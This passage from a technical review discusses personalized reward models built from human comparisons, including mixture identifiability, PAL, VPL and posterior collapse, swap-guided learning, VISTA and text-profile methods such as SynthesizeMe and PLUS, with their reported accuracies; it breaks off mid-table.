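Two choices per rater can reveal that lasting differences exist, but not what those differences are. Suppose the population instead split into equal halves, one choosing the brief answer 97% of the time and the other 19%. The overall rate would still be 58%, and two choices by the same rater would still agree 82% of the time. A third choice distinguishes the two populations, since about 44% of raters would choose the brief answer three times in a row in the original population and 46% in the alternative. Because this difference is small, estimating the types accurately takes far more raters than detecting that types exist.

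Raters can also disagree because the question forces them to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparison data can separate lasting differences between people from ties that raters had to break because they couldn't report them. In the running example, 58% could mean that 16% of raters always want the brief answer and the other 84% have no preference and pick at random. Letting raters answer "no preference" would show this directly.

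Nor can repeated comparisons explain why a difference lasts, since a shared misconception produces choices as consistent as a shared taste does.

### What anonymous comparisons can identify

Most public comparison datasets do not show which choices came from the same rater. If the comparisons cover more than two answers, these anonymous choices still contain some evidence of a mixture of preference types. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring a brief answer to a detailed one equal the log-odds of brief over medium plus those of medium over detailed, but a mixture of types breaks this rule.

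Suppose both types place a medium-length answer halfway between brief and detailed ones. Type A then chooses brief over medium 75% of the time and type B does so 25% of the time. The pooled rate is 55%, both for brief over medium and for medium over detailed. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rates would predict that brief beats detailed 60% of the time, but the true rate is 58%. Detecting a gap that small with reasonable confidence would take roughly 8,000 comparisons of each pair. If each person's choices were linked, a few dozen people could be enough to reveal the same types.

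In some populations even this trace is missing. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction that is easy to adapt to answers. In the adapted version, raters compare an answer with a joke, an answer with an anecdote, and several plain answers that everyone values at 0. In one population, half the raters value both the joke and the anecdote at 2.2, and the other half value both at −2.2. In another, half value the joke at 2.2 and the anecdote at −2.2, and the other half reverse these values. Every pair of answers splits 50–50 in both populations.

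A personalized system would need to tell these populations apart, because a user who picks the joke over a plain answer probably also wants the anecdote in the first population and probably dislikes it in the second. Unlimited anonymous comparisons would not reveal which population the raters come from, but two comparisons from each rater would. Raters who prefer the joke to a plain answer also prefer the anecdote to a plain answer 82% of the time in the first population (90% × 90% + 10% × 10%) and 18% of the time in the second.

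Zhang and colleagues prove, as their main result, that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is "generically identifiable" if raters compare at least five answers. The pairwise choice probabilities then determine both types' rewards and shares, up to the order of the types, except in a set of cases with zero volume among all possible rewards and shares. Counting equations and unknowns suggests why they need five answers. With n answers, each type has n − 1 free rewards, and the share adds one more unknown. Each pair of answers gives one equation, so four answers give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine unknowns.

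Because the equations are nonlinear, having enough of them does not guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues rewrote them as polynomials and used algebra software to check one set of rewards and shares. The only solutions were the true one and the same one with the types swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this count of solutions from one well-behaved case to almost all cases. Zhang and colleagues then added items one at a time.

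The theorem describes what unlimited data could determine. It assumes exact choice probabilities for every pair among the same five items, whereas a language-model dataset often contains a single comparison per prompt. A population close to one of the exceptional cases would also be very hard to resolve with finite data. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of mixtures of three or more types.

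*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, stating that pairwise choices alone cannot identify raters' hidden types and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The two claims are compatible if this pessimistic one is about identifying types in every possible population, since generic identifiability allows exceptions and Zhang and colleagues treat only two types. Both claims fit the lesson of the repeated comparisons because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, all the pairwise preferences in a ranking come from the same person. A ranking therefore supplies linked choices even when the rater is anonymous.

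Fitting a mixture to anonymous choices also makes the result hard to interpret. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a mixture in which each type picks at random with some probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. On synthetic data, their method recovered up to four types well and did worse with five. They also applied it to human choices from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They estimated about 2.6 types, using a count that gives less weight to small types.

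These types may not be groups of people, because the model draws a type separately for each comparison. One person who weighs different principles on different occasions could produce the same pattern. Chawla and colleagues found nearly four types in the repeated answers of a single language model, GPT-OSS 20B, to the same dilemmas. They found about three when another model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, judged which of two American cities had more inhabitants. Since that question has a correct answer, at least some of the types in the city comparisons must reflect patterns of error.

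### Blends of prototypes

A mixture model assigns each person to one type, although the assignment may be uncertain. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for pluralistic alignment, instead learns K prototypes and describes each person as a blend of them. It builds on the ideal-point model from psychology, in which people prefer whatever lies closest to an imagined ideal.

Chen and colleagues score answers by their distance from that ideal, so lower scores are better. With the sign reversed to match an ordinary reward, one version of PAL computes

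rᵢ(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵢ)‖², where aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ pₖ

Here f is a learned function that places answers in a space where nearby answers appeal to similar people. Person i's ideal point aᵢ is a weighted average of the prototypes p₁ to p_K, with non-negative weights wᵢₖ that sum to 1. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards determines the probability of choosing each. A second version lets the ideal point change with the prompt and scores answers by their similarity to that point.

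Blending prototypes is different from being uncertain about a person's type. In this example, one prototype is at the brief answer and the other is at the detailed answer, with a squared distance of 2.2 between them. A person with all the weight on the brief prototype has a reward gap of +2.2 and chooses the brief answer 90% of the time, like type A. A person with a weight of 0.75 on that prototype has a gap of +1.1 and chooses the brief answer 75% of the time. More data would confirm that weight. In the mixture model, however, a 75% probability of type A reflects incomplete evidence, and further choices would push it towards 0 or 100%.

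PAL learns f and the prototypes from everyone's comparisons and each person's weights from their own comparisons, so it needs to know during training which rater made each comparison. For a new user, it keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. Before the user has made any choices, it can use the average of earlier users' weights.

Sharing most of the model means each person has to make fewer comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a linear f and enough raters, the number required per person grows roughly in proportion to K. In an earlier result without prototypes, it grew with the number of dimensions used to represent answers, which may be in the hundreds or thousands.

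The clearest experimental gain was for new users. Chen and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts and simulated raters, a majority of whom always favoured the longer summary and a minority the shorter. They compared PAL with a personalized version of direct preference optimization, which trains the language model itself on comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy for raters in the training data | Accuracy for new users |
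|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimization | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalized direct preference optimization | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL with two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL had ten comparisons from each new user, while the personalized baseline treated all new users alike. The task was close to ideal for PAL, because every comparison depended on length and the two prototypes matched the two groups the researchers had built in.

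On real preferences between computer-generated images, PAL reached about 70% accuracy, against 68% for PickScore, a reward model with more than 150 times as many trained parameters. Chen and colleagues report that PAL could beat the existing models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same rewards, so personalization does not explain the gain. They suspect that the raters' strict instructions had removed most of the disagreement. When they created disagreement by tinting images red or blue and assigning each group a favourite colour, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a pooled model reached 75.4%. None of these tests involved real disagreement over chat answers, which is a harder test of whether a few prototypes are enough.

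PAL's weighted average always lies between the prototypes, so it cannot represent a user whose tastes are more extreme than all of them. If a user wants answers even shorter than those the brief prototype represents, PAL can at best assign them that prototype.

### How varied the users must be

PAL's limit raises the wider question of which raters a developer needs. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies it for models in which a person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features:

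rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

The feature list φ(x, y) describes the answer, and λᵢ holds person i's weights. A weighted sum of K reward functions has this form, with the K rewards as the features and their weights as λᵢ.

Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change some user's best answer. Weights that span all the dimensions of φ satisfy this condition, but a full span is not required. If one feature were warmth and no user's choices depended on it, the comparisons could not correct an error in how the model represented warmth. Having many users does not satisfy the condition if they all want the same thing.

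Kang measures success by regret, the reward lost when the system's top choice for a user is not the user's best answer. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly refits the model and acts on the result has bounded regret, meaning its total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the condition fails, the theorem implies that the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang therefore describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient for efficient personalization.

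The guarantee holds only if the learner knows which user made each choice and each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends the margin as a way of ignoring differences too small to notice, but many real comparisons are close. All the evidence comes from simulation. The main run had 10 users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, which is more than any real rater makes. Losses had levelled off by the halfway point.

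The claim that diversity is necessary is harder to assess. Kang also assumes that the set of candidate reward models is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. If two candidates gave nearly identical scores to every user, the fixed margin would then force them to recommend the same answers. This seems to rule out the case where diversity fails, in which nearly indistinguishable candidates recommend different answers. Kang's theorem for previously collected data is consistent with this reading, because its guarantee follows from the margin and compactness assumptions without a separate diversity requirement. It is safer to conclude that varied raters help a model learn features that matter to users, and that exactly when they are necessary is still unsettled.

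### Learning from anonymized feedback

PAL and Kang's learner both require each training comparison to be labelled with the person who made it. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method called P3L that avoids this requirement. P3L adapts an earlier method for language-model rewards to simulated robots and vehicles, where people compare two recordings of behaviour instead of two answers.

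In the anonymized version, a neural network first learns to summarize each recording as a list of numbers, without using any preferences. For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction and its opposite become candidate rewards. For example, one direction might favour speed and its opposite slowness.

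Finally, a new user answers some queries, and the method weights each candidate direction v by how well it explains the answers:

weight of v ∝ exp(average of log σ(v · (preferred − rejected)))

The user's reward is a weighted sum of the candidates. In effect, P3L needs linked choices only from the new user during personalization, not from the crowd.

This does not contradict the limits on anonymous data, because P3L never estimates which types exist or how common they are. It may also learn little from the crowd's choices. Reversing a choice turns a difference d into −d, which contributes just as much to the variation along any direction. The choices therefore affect the candidate directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. When raters' opposite tastes cancel out, that average is near zero, and the directions mostly reflect how the recordings differ.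 A taste that accounts for little of that variation could be missing from the candidate directions.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated users who each cared about one objective, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. Without rater identities, P3L predicted between 72% and 94% of held-out choices across six settings and beat a single pooled reward model in all of them. It also beat variational preference learning, which had access to rater identities. Adding identities improved P3L in most settings, for example raising its accuracy from 78% to 88% on a simulated humanoid.

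More accurate predictions of users' choices did not always make the robot perform better. In a simulated kitchen where users wanted one of four tasks, the anonymized version of P3L predicted 72% of choices, but the robot trained on its rewards completed the user's task only 5% of the time. With rater identities, P3L predicted 78% of choices and the robot succeeded 66% of the time. Variational preference learning predicted choices little better than chance, yet the robot trained with it succeeded 10% of the time. Kalra and colleagues did not test P3L on language models, whose responses differ in many more ways than a robot's movements do.

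## Inferring a continuous user vector with variational preference learning

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which gives each person a user vector, a learned list of numbers that can vary continuously. A neural network computes the vector from some of the person's comparisons in one pass, so a new user requires no further training. Unlike methods based on preference types or prototypes, VPL doesn't restrict users to a few patterns and blends of them, and the developer doesn't have to choose a number of types.

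### The encoder and the reward model

VPL consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder turns a person's comparisons into a distribution over user vectors, and the reward model scores answers with the help of a vector from that distribution. The version for language models works as follows:

1. A pre-trained language model converts each answer, together with its prompt, into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content.
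2. For each comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the two answers with a label for the one the person chose.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each comparison, merges the results into a single summary of the person.
4. From this summary, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every number in the user vector.
5. The system draws a vector z = μ + s × ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
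6. The reward model receives z and the embedding of a new answer, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

The Bradley–Terry model then turns the rewards into choice probabilities as usual. Poddar and colleagues gave the vector 512 numbers when they built VPL on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 1,024 when they used the larger Llama 2. None of the numbers has a preset meaning. The standard deviations should be small for a person whose choices consistently indicate the same preferences and large for one whose choices give little information about their preferences.

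With larger datasets, the encoder learned well only if it saw varied evidence about each person. So for every comparison the reward model had to predict, the researchers gave the encoder four or eight different samples of the same person's other choices.

### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the recorded choices, averaged over all possible user vectors. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so VPL maximizes a substitute that comes from variational autoencoders, a standard type of model with hidden variables:

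average of log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − β × KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The average is over people, their comparisons and the vectors drawn for them. The log σ term is the usual comparison loss with its sign reversed, so it is higher when the vector helps the reward model predict the person's choices.

The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior p, the distribution VPL assumes before it has any information about the person. With a standard normal prior, each number in the vector contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is 0 if μ = 0 and s = 1, and about 2.3 if μ = 2 and s = 0.5. A confident estimate of someone's tastes therefore lowers the objective unless it improves the predictions enough to compensate. The penalty also keeps different people's vectors in the same region, so the reward model can handle a vector drawn from the prior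 for a user who has made no comparisons. With β = 1, the objective is called an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log-probability that training would ideally maximize.

In the running example of brief and detailed answers, knowing a person's type lowers the average loss per comparison by 0.355. A vector that always reveals the type adds at least 0.67 to the KL term on average, because that is the entropy of a 60–40 split. With β = 1, the best solution is therefore to ignore the type unless the same vector helps predict at least two comparisons.

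Developers can reduce β to avoid this. Poddar and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for one of their language datasets and to 0 for the other, which turned the penalty off. With no penalty, nothing in the objective discourages overconfident estimates, so the standard deviations are a poor measure of uncertainty about a person. At cold start, a vector drawn from the prior may also be unlike any that the reward model received during training.

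### Putting rewards on a common scale

A person's choices don't determine the overall level of their rewards, and they reveal little about how large a big gap between two rewards is. With a gap of 5, the person is predicted to choose the higher-reward answer 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 10, more than 99.99%. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced rewards on vastly different scales. This can disrupt the training of a single system for all users, because the users with the largest rewards influence it most.

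Their remedy is to replace each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer the answer to others in a comparison set:

scaled r(x, y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))

The scaled reward is a Borda count for one person. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for one user and 0, 20 and 40 for another. The scaled rewards run from 0.21 to 0.79 for the first user and from 0.17 to 0.83 for the second (each answer counts as tying with itself). Scaling makes the two ranges similar, but it also removes most of the difference between a strong preference and an overwhelming one, and the result depends on which answers are in the comparison set.

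Poddar and colleagues tested the reward scaling on simulated control tasks, but not on a language model. In a maze where users wanted an agent to reach different places, the agent succeeded more often with this scaling than with unscaled rewards or simpler corrections. With a robot arm, dividing all rewards by the largest one worked about as well as the scaling.

### Choosing which questions to ask

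Some comparisons are more informative about a new user than others. VPL can select these using mutual information, the amount by which the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about the user vector. Poddar and colleagues draw many random batches of two to eight comparisons. They compute each batch's mutual information by running the encoder on every possible pattern of answers, treating all patterns as equally likely, and keep the batch with the highest value. Every new user then gets the same comparisons, regardless of their earlier answers.

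In the simulated control tasks, the system needed answers to only half as many of these questions as randomly chosen ones to perform equally well. The calculation relies on the encoder's standard deviations, so it may work less well for a language model trained with β = 0.

### Results with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues found no large dataset of diverse users' preferences between chat responses, so they simulated the users. Their simplest test used pet descriptions written by GPT-4. Two simulated users both liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other preferred cats to dogs. A pooled reward model, which couldn't tell the two users apart, was right on 95% of all comparisons but only 63% of those between dogs and cats. VPL was right on every comparison between dogs and cats.

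A harder test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs of answers scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always preferred the answer that scored higher on one criterion. One version had two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and another had a user for each of the four criteria. The encoder read up to eight of a user's comparisons, drawn from a fixed set that served as a survey.

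| Test | Pooled reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% |
| Two users, Llama 2 | 47.17% | 76.41% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% |

Distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of rewards without identifying the user, did about as well as the pooled model.

The design favoured VPL. The researchers removed every pair on which the two users agreed or had no preference, leaving about 4,000 pairs, or about 6% of the original dataset. Each remaining pair appeared with both users' opposite choices, so a pooled model could not be expected to exceed 50% accuracy. If VPL had matched the pooled model on the removed pairs, its 25-point advantage would have shrunk to less than 2 points across the full dataset. With four users, the researchers kept pairs on which at least two users disagreed, and VPL's advantage was 8 points.

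The simulated users were also unusually easy to identify. Each had a single fixed criterion, whereas real people's tastes can change with the subject. Because the two users disagreed on every remaining pair, one answer was in principle enough to tell them apart. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that the same users appeared in training and testing, so the results don't show how well VPL adapts to people with new tastes.

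Even in these conditions, identifying the user was difficult when there were four. Poddar and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model for the honesty user alone, and it was right on 77% of that user's comparisons. VPL, which had to infer which criterion each user cared about, averaged 61% across all four users. It also scored 77% when trained on the honesty user alone, so adding a user vector did not reduce accuracy when personalization was unnecessary.

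To test what happens when users answer the survey carelessly, the researchers also reversed some of the choices that a trained model's encoder read. With 25% of the choices reversed, VPL was still more accurate than the pooled model, and it was more robust when the encoder read more comparisons. With 50% reversed, VPL did no better than the pooled model, because the choices contained no information about the user.

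The encoder can still infer a user's type despite some errors in the comparisons, but it needs more of them. In the running example, a type A user chooses the brief answer 90% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the choices at random lowers the rate to 70%, so each brief answer multiplies the odds of type A by 2.3 instead of 9.

### Posterior collapse

VPL fails if the reward model learns to ignore the user vector and so scores each response the same for every user, a problem called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this happened repeatedly when researchers trained VPL on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 models, which are larger and newer than GPT-2.

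They trace the problem to two conditions. First, the encoder must find a person's taste in a few pairs of long texts that differ in topic, tone, accuracy and length, and noisy or ambiguous choices make this harder. Second, a powerful reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and the answers alone. Early in training, the user vector is mostly noise, so the reward model improves fastest by giving it less weight. The encoder learns only through the vector's effect on the rewards, so once that effect is small, the encoder gets little useful feedback and the KL term pulls its output towards the prior for every user.

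The researchers confirmed the collapse by replacing the inferred vectors with random noise from the prior, which hardly changed the predictions in the collapsed runs. They also counted active units, the numbers in the vector whose means vary noticeably between users. On the version with four users, VPL had no active units with either of two Llama models, and it was about 57% accurate, the same as a pooled model.

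VPL can collapse even when the KL penalty is small. The researchers used values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, too small for the penalty to have much direct effect on the objective. With two users, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest value but not at the middle one, so tuning β does not reliably solve the problem. The original experiments used β = 0 on UltraFeedback, which may partly explain why Poddar and colleagues did not report a collapse.

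Active units do not guarantee a useful vector. In one run with two users and the larger Llama model, 91% of the units were active, yet VPL predicted 62.7% of choices correctly and the pooled model 62.6%. The encoder produced different vectors for different users, but the vectors did not help predict the users' choices.

### Reversing a person's choices

The researchers' solution starts by creating an imaginary opposite of each user. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in the person's comparisons, so someone who always picked brief answers becomes someone who always picked detailed ones. In a pets experiment where VPL worked well, this swap roughly negated every mean in the user vector and left the standard deviations almost unchanged. In a collapsed run, the swap had no effect on either.

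Their method, swap-guided preference learning, turns this observation into an extra training loss. With μ′ and ℓ′ for the means and log-variances after the swap, the loss is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weight of the second half is η. The first half of the loss is 1 for an encoder that gives everyone the same nonzero means and 0 for one that reverses them exactly.

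Alongside this loss, the method uses a more flexible distribution for the user vector. The encoder outputs an additional list of numbers, c, and the method computes it again as c′ for the swapped comparisons. Swapping the person's choices flips the sign of the half-difference (c − c′)/2, while the average (c + c′)/2 stays the same and can represent background such as the topic. A series of transformations then shifts the vector according to the half-difference and stretches it according to the average. The reward model also changes, with the user vector now rescaling and shifting the answer's embedding directly. This allows a clear preference to change the rewards substantially and an uncertain one to change them very little.

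The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly with the larger Llama model.

| Test | Pooled reward model | VPL | Swap-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four users | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The swap-guided method did not collapse in any of these tests, and it took less than 2% longer to train than VPL. It scored about 5 points higher than pooling with four users, but only 1 point higher with two. Pooling scored 50% on the original data, which was an even set of opposite choices, but 63% on this two-user version. This version was therefore not an even set of opposite choices, and the gains in the two studies are not directly comparable.

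The loss that requires the vector to reverse was not enough on its own. With four users and the larger model, adding only this loss to VPL left accuracy at 57.2% and no active units, possibly because the cosine does not depend on a vector's length. Very small means can therefore reverse perfectly and still have no effect on the reward model's output. Combining the loss with the more flexible distribution raised accuracy to 62.1%, but so did combining that distribution with the change to the reward model, without the loss. Much of the benefit thus appears to come from using the swap inside the transformations.

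The change to the reward model mattered more when the data contained errors. The researchers reversed 25% of the choices in the data with four users and trained the smaller Llama model on it. With the change, the model's accuracy was 61.4%, almost the same as without the errors, but it fell to 58.1% when they removed the change.

### Weights on shared reward features

Barreto and colleagues also avoid the problem of a fragile encoder, by not using one. They describe each person as a set of weights on learned reward features that everyone shares, the same form that Kang's theory of user diversity assumes. This form is called low-rank because a few features determine a very large table of rewards. For 1,000 users and 10,000 answers, a full table would have 10 million entries, but with 32 features, they can all be computed from 32,000 weights and 320,000 feature values.

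Training learns the features and the raters' weights together from comparisons labelled with each rater's identity. As in PAL, adapting to a new user means fitting only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so any local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum. Unlike the blends in PAL, the weights can be negative or larger than any rater's, so the model can represent more extreme tastes than those in the training data. However, the fit gives only a single best estimate of the weights, whereas VPL gives a distribution over possible vectors.

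Barreto and colleagues also analysed how many raters a developer needs. They bounded the gap between the average loss on the training data and the average loss for the whole population of users. With many raters, the bound is proportional to the square root of

(1/m) × [variation within raters / n + variation between raters]

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. More comparisons per rater reduce only the variation within raters, so the bound never reaches zero for a fixed group of people. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is smallest with one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. But the bound describes how representative the training loss is. It does not show that a model can learn how tastes go together from single choices, which, as the mixture models showed, may be impossible without several comparisons from the same person.

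To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allowed for 8,192 different users. The model had to learn its own features from comparisons on UltraFeedback, without being given the properties. With 32 features and ten comparisons from each user, it correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 users not seen in training.

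Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving it unchanged. Pooled training does little to make the model represent a property that some raters like and others dislike equally, because their opposing choices cancel out. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose language models from 2024, performed at chance when given the ten comparisons in a prompt.

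As in the tests of VPL, the simulation suited the method, because the users' preferences were weighted sums of fixed properties with no random error. On a close copy of VPL's test with four users, the feature model scored 61.61%, almost the same as the 61.49% that Poddar and colleagues had reported for VPL. The simpler design therefore matched the encoder for users who had appeared in training.

Barreto and colleagues also used public reward models as stand-ins for users, since people's comparisons had shaped those models' scores. After removing examples with little disagreement, they trained on all but one of the models and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The feature model matched or beat the pooled baseline in most cases. However, each stand-in represented the average of many people rather than an individual.

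### Another person's vector

As with the judges that read attribute lists, high accuracy alone does not show that a personalized model has learned anything about the person. A shuffled-user control tests this by giving the trained model another person's vector and measuring how much its accuracy falls. The control changes only which vector is paired with which person, leaving the network, its training and the set of vectors the same. If accuracy does not change, personalization is contributing nothing.

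In the running example, a model that knows each person's type is right 90% of the time. If it instead receives the type of a randomly chosen person, the two types match 52% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 ≈ 52%. This is worse than the 58% accuracy of a pooled model, which has no personal information, because a wrong vector misleads the model. The drop from 90% to 52% shows that the model relies on the vector, and the difference between 90% and 58% shows how much users gain over pooling. A collapsed model would score 58% whichever vector it received.

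In *VISTA* (October 2026), Xu, Adams and colleagues used both controls. VISTA combines stated attributes with a latent-variable model by inferring a vector of 32 numbers from a person's survey answers. It builds on VPL's encoder and adds the swap-guided loss to prevent collapse. The researchers rewrote each survey question as a choice between opposing statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its negation. A scoring model then predicts which statement the person would choose, much as a reward model predicts a choice between answers.

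The table gives its accuracy on questions that were not in the encoder's input. The World Values Survey data came from people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and PrimeX is a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world. The food data came from simulated users whose choices were so noisy that even a perfect model would be right only 66% of the time.

| Data | Own vector | No personal information | Another person's vector |
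|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| PrimeX | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Simulated food preferences | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |

The vectors clearly contained information about individuals, but the benefit varied widely. For real people, the gain over a model with no personal information was 6.2 points on the World Values Survey, rising to 12.3 on questions that divided the public, and 1.8 points on PrimeX. VISTA was somewhat more accurate than PAL, the prototype method, on the World Values Survey and about equal to it on PrimeX, so a continuous vector had a modest advantage over a few prototypes.

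VISTA also uses the user vector to steer a frozen Llama 3 model. A second network converts the vector into an adjustment to the model's internal activations, and the model then answers the survey questions in the person's place. On the World Values Survey, the steered model was right 64.9% of the time with the person's own vector, 63.3% with an average vector and 62.6% with another person's. Even with the correct vector, it was less accurate than the scoring model was with no personal information (72.7%), so much of the scoring model's ability to predict people's answers did not carry over to the language model.

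On PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points on questions where the person disagreed with the majority, but lowered it by 3.7 points where the person agreed. Xu and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect when steering is likely to reduce accuracy and avoid using it in those cases.

VISTA chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, whereas VPL uses a fixed batch. It picks the question that should reveal most about how the person would answer the target questions, and stops when the best remaining question would add little compared with the first. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions on average, and those answers provided 94% of the accuracy gain from using all of a person's answers. On PrimeX, it asked about a quarter of the available questions and obtained 63% of the gain.

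## Inferred user descriptions that people can read

A text profile serves the same purpose as a user vector, but the person it describes can read and check it. It states the person's preferences in ordinary language, such as "prefers short answers that begin with the conclusion". A language model writes the profile after reading the person's past choices.

Text profiles share features with both families of personalized reward models. Like a latent variable, a text profile is inferred from the person's choices, so it can be wrong, and it contains little about someone who has made no choices. But it enters the reward model as text, like a stated attribute in a judge's prompt, so the model can use what it has already learned about the words. One language model can also use a profile that another wrote, whereas a user vector works only with the network trained on it.

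### Guessing reasons and testing them

A choice does not reveal its reason. Someone who picked a brief answer may have wanted brevity, or the brief answer may simply have been the correct one. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, address this problem for users who have often made only 5 to 15 comparisons. Their method, SynthesizeMe, guesses at reasons and keeps those that help to predict the same person's other choices:

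1. A language model reads a prompt and two answers, explains which one the user might prefer and why, and makes a prediction. It has no information about the user yet, so Ryan and colleagues call this reasoning "purely speculation". The method discards every explanation that led to a wrong prediction.
2. The method repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons. It keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few comparisons it has held out.
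3. The language model turns the surviving explanations, and the choices they explain, into a short description of the user called a persona.
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model goes through the comparisons again. The method makes ten more attempts and selects the past examples that best predict the held-out choices.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a general-purpose judge or the input of a trained reward model. Ryan and colleagues also used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for writing personas. They ran it only on PRISM, the international collection of chats, but the improved instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models.

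With so few comparisons, a wrong explanation can pass the test on held-out choices by luck. Suppose the method holds out four comparisons and each set of explanations predicts them no better than chance. A single set has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, but the chance that at least one of ten independent sets does so is about 48%.

The first filter may also remove some of the most informative choices. A model with no information about the user tends to predict what most people would choose, so it will be wrong mostly on comparisons where this user differs from the majority. The method discards the explanations for those comparisons. SynthesizeMe can add up to four comparisons without explanations, which may restore some of the lost choices.

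### Training the summarizer with the reward model

Nam and colleagues judge a profile only by how useful it is to the reward model, instead of searching for reasons. Their method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), trains two language models together to reduce the usual comparison loss. A summarizer writes a profile z from a user's past conversations, and a reward model scores new answers with z in its prompt.

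The reward model can learn from this loss in the ordinary way. The summarizer cannot, because it picks its words one at a time and nobody can tell how useful they are until the summary is complete. PLUS therefore trains it by reinforcement learning:

1. The summarizer reads a few of the user's past choices and writes a summary, with instructions to stay under 50 or 100 words.
2. The reward model reads the summary and scores the two answers in another of the user's comparisons.
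3. The summarizer earns that comparison's loss with the sign reversed, so it earns more when its summary helps the reward model predict the user's choice.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes summaries that earned more than expected more likely.
5. The reward model trains on the same comparisons with the new summaries, and the cycle starts again.

The effect is easiest to see with simulated users who want to read about either cats or dogs. Before training, the summarizer described one user as preferring short, factual information and disliking anecdotes, but did not mention the animal. After training, it described a user as interested in cats and not in dogs.

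On UltraFeedback, where each simulated user cares about one quality of an answer, PLUS correctly predicted 69.4% of choices with two users, compared with 58.4% for variational preference learning and 59.9% for an untrained summarizer. A reward model that received the user's criterion directly scored 69.0%, so the summaries were about as useful as the criterion itself. With four users, PLUS scored 61.8%, pooling 52.7%, and the model with the criterion 71.4%, so PLUS achieved about half of the possible gain over pooling.

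PLUS did almost as well when the summarizer saw only the answers that users had chosen, scoring 68.3% with two users and 62.5% with four. This matters because chatbots usually show one answer at a time. However, users may dislike the answer in an ordinary chat log, whereas the summarizer here always saw the preferred answer of a pair.

### New users and new topics

For new users and conversation topics, Nam and colleagues claim a 25% improvement over "the best personalized reward model technique used for RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but they do not show how they calculated it. The closest result comes from a test in which they trained on the cat and dog users and then switched to users who preferred rabbits or birds. PLUS scored 93.7%, and a reward model given the past comparisons instead of a summary scored 72.5%. The difference is 21 percentage points, or 29% in relative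 terms. This test used simulated users whose whole preference fits in one short sentence.

The same methods performed very differently on PRISM, whose participants are real people. The table gives the share of choices that each trained reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | New simulated users, new animals | Known PRISM users, new conversations | New PRISM users |
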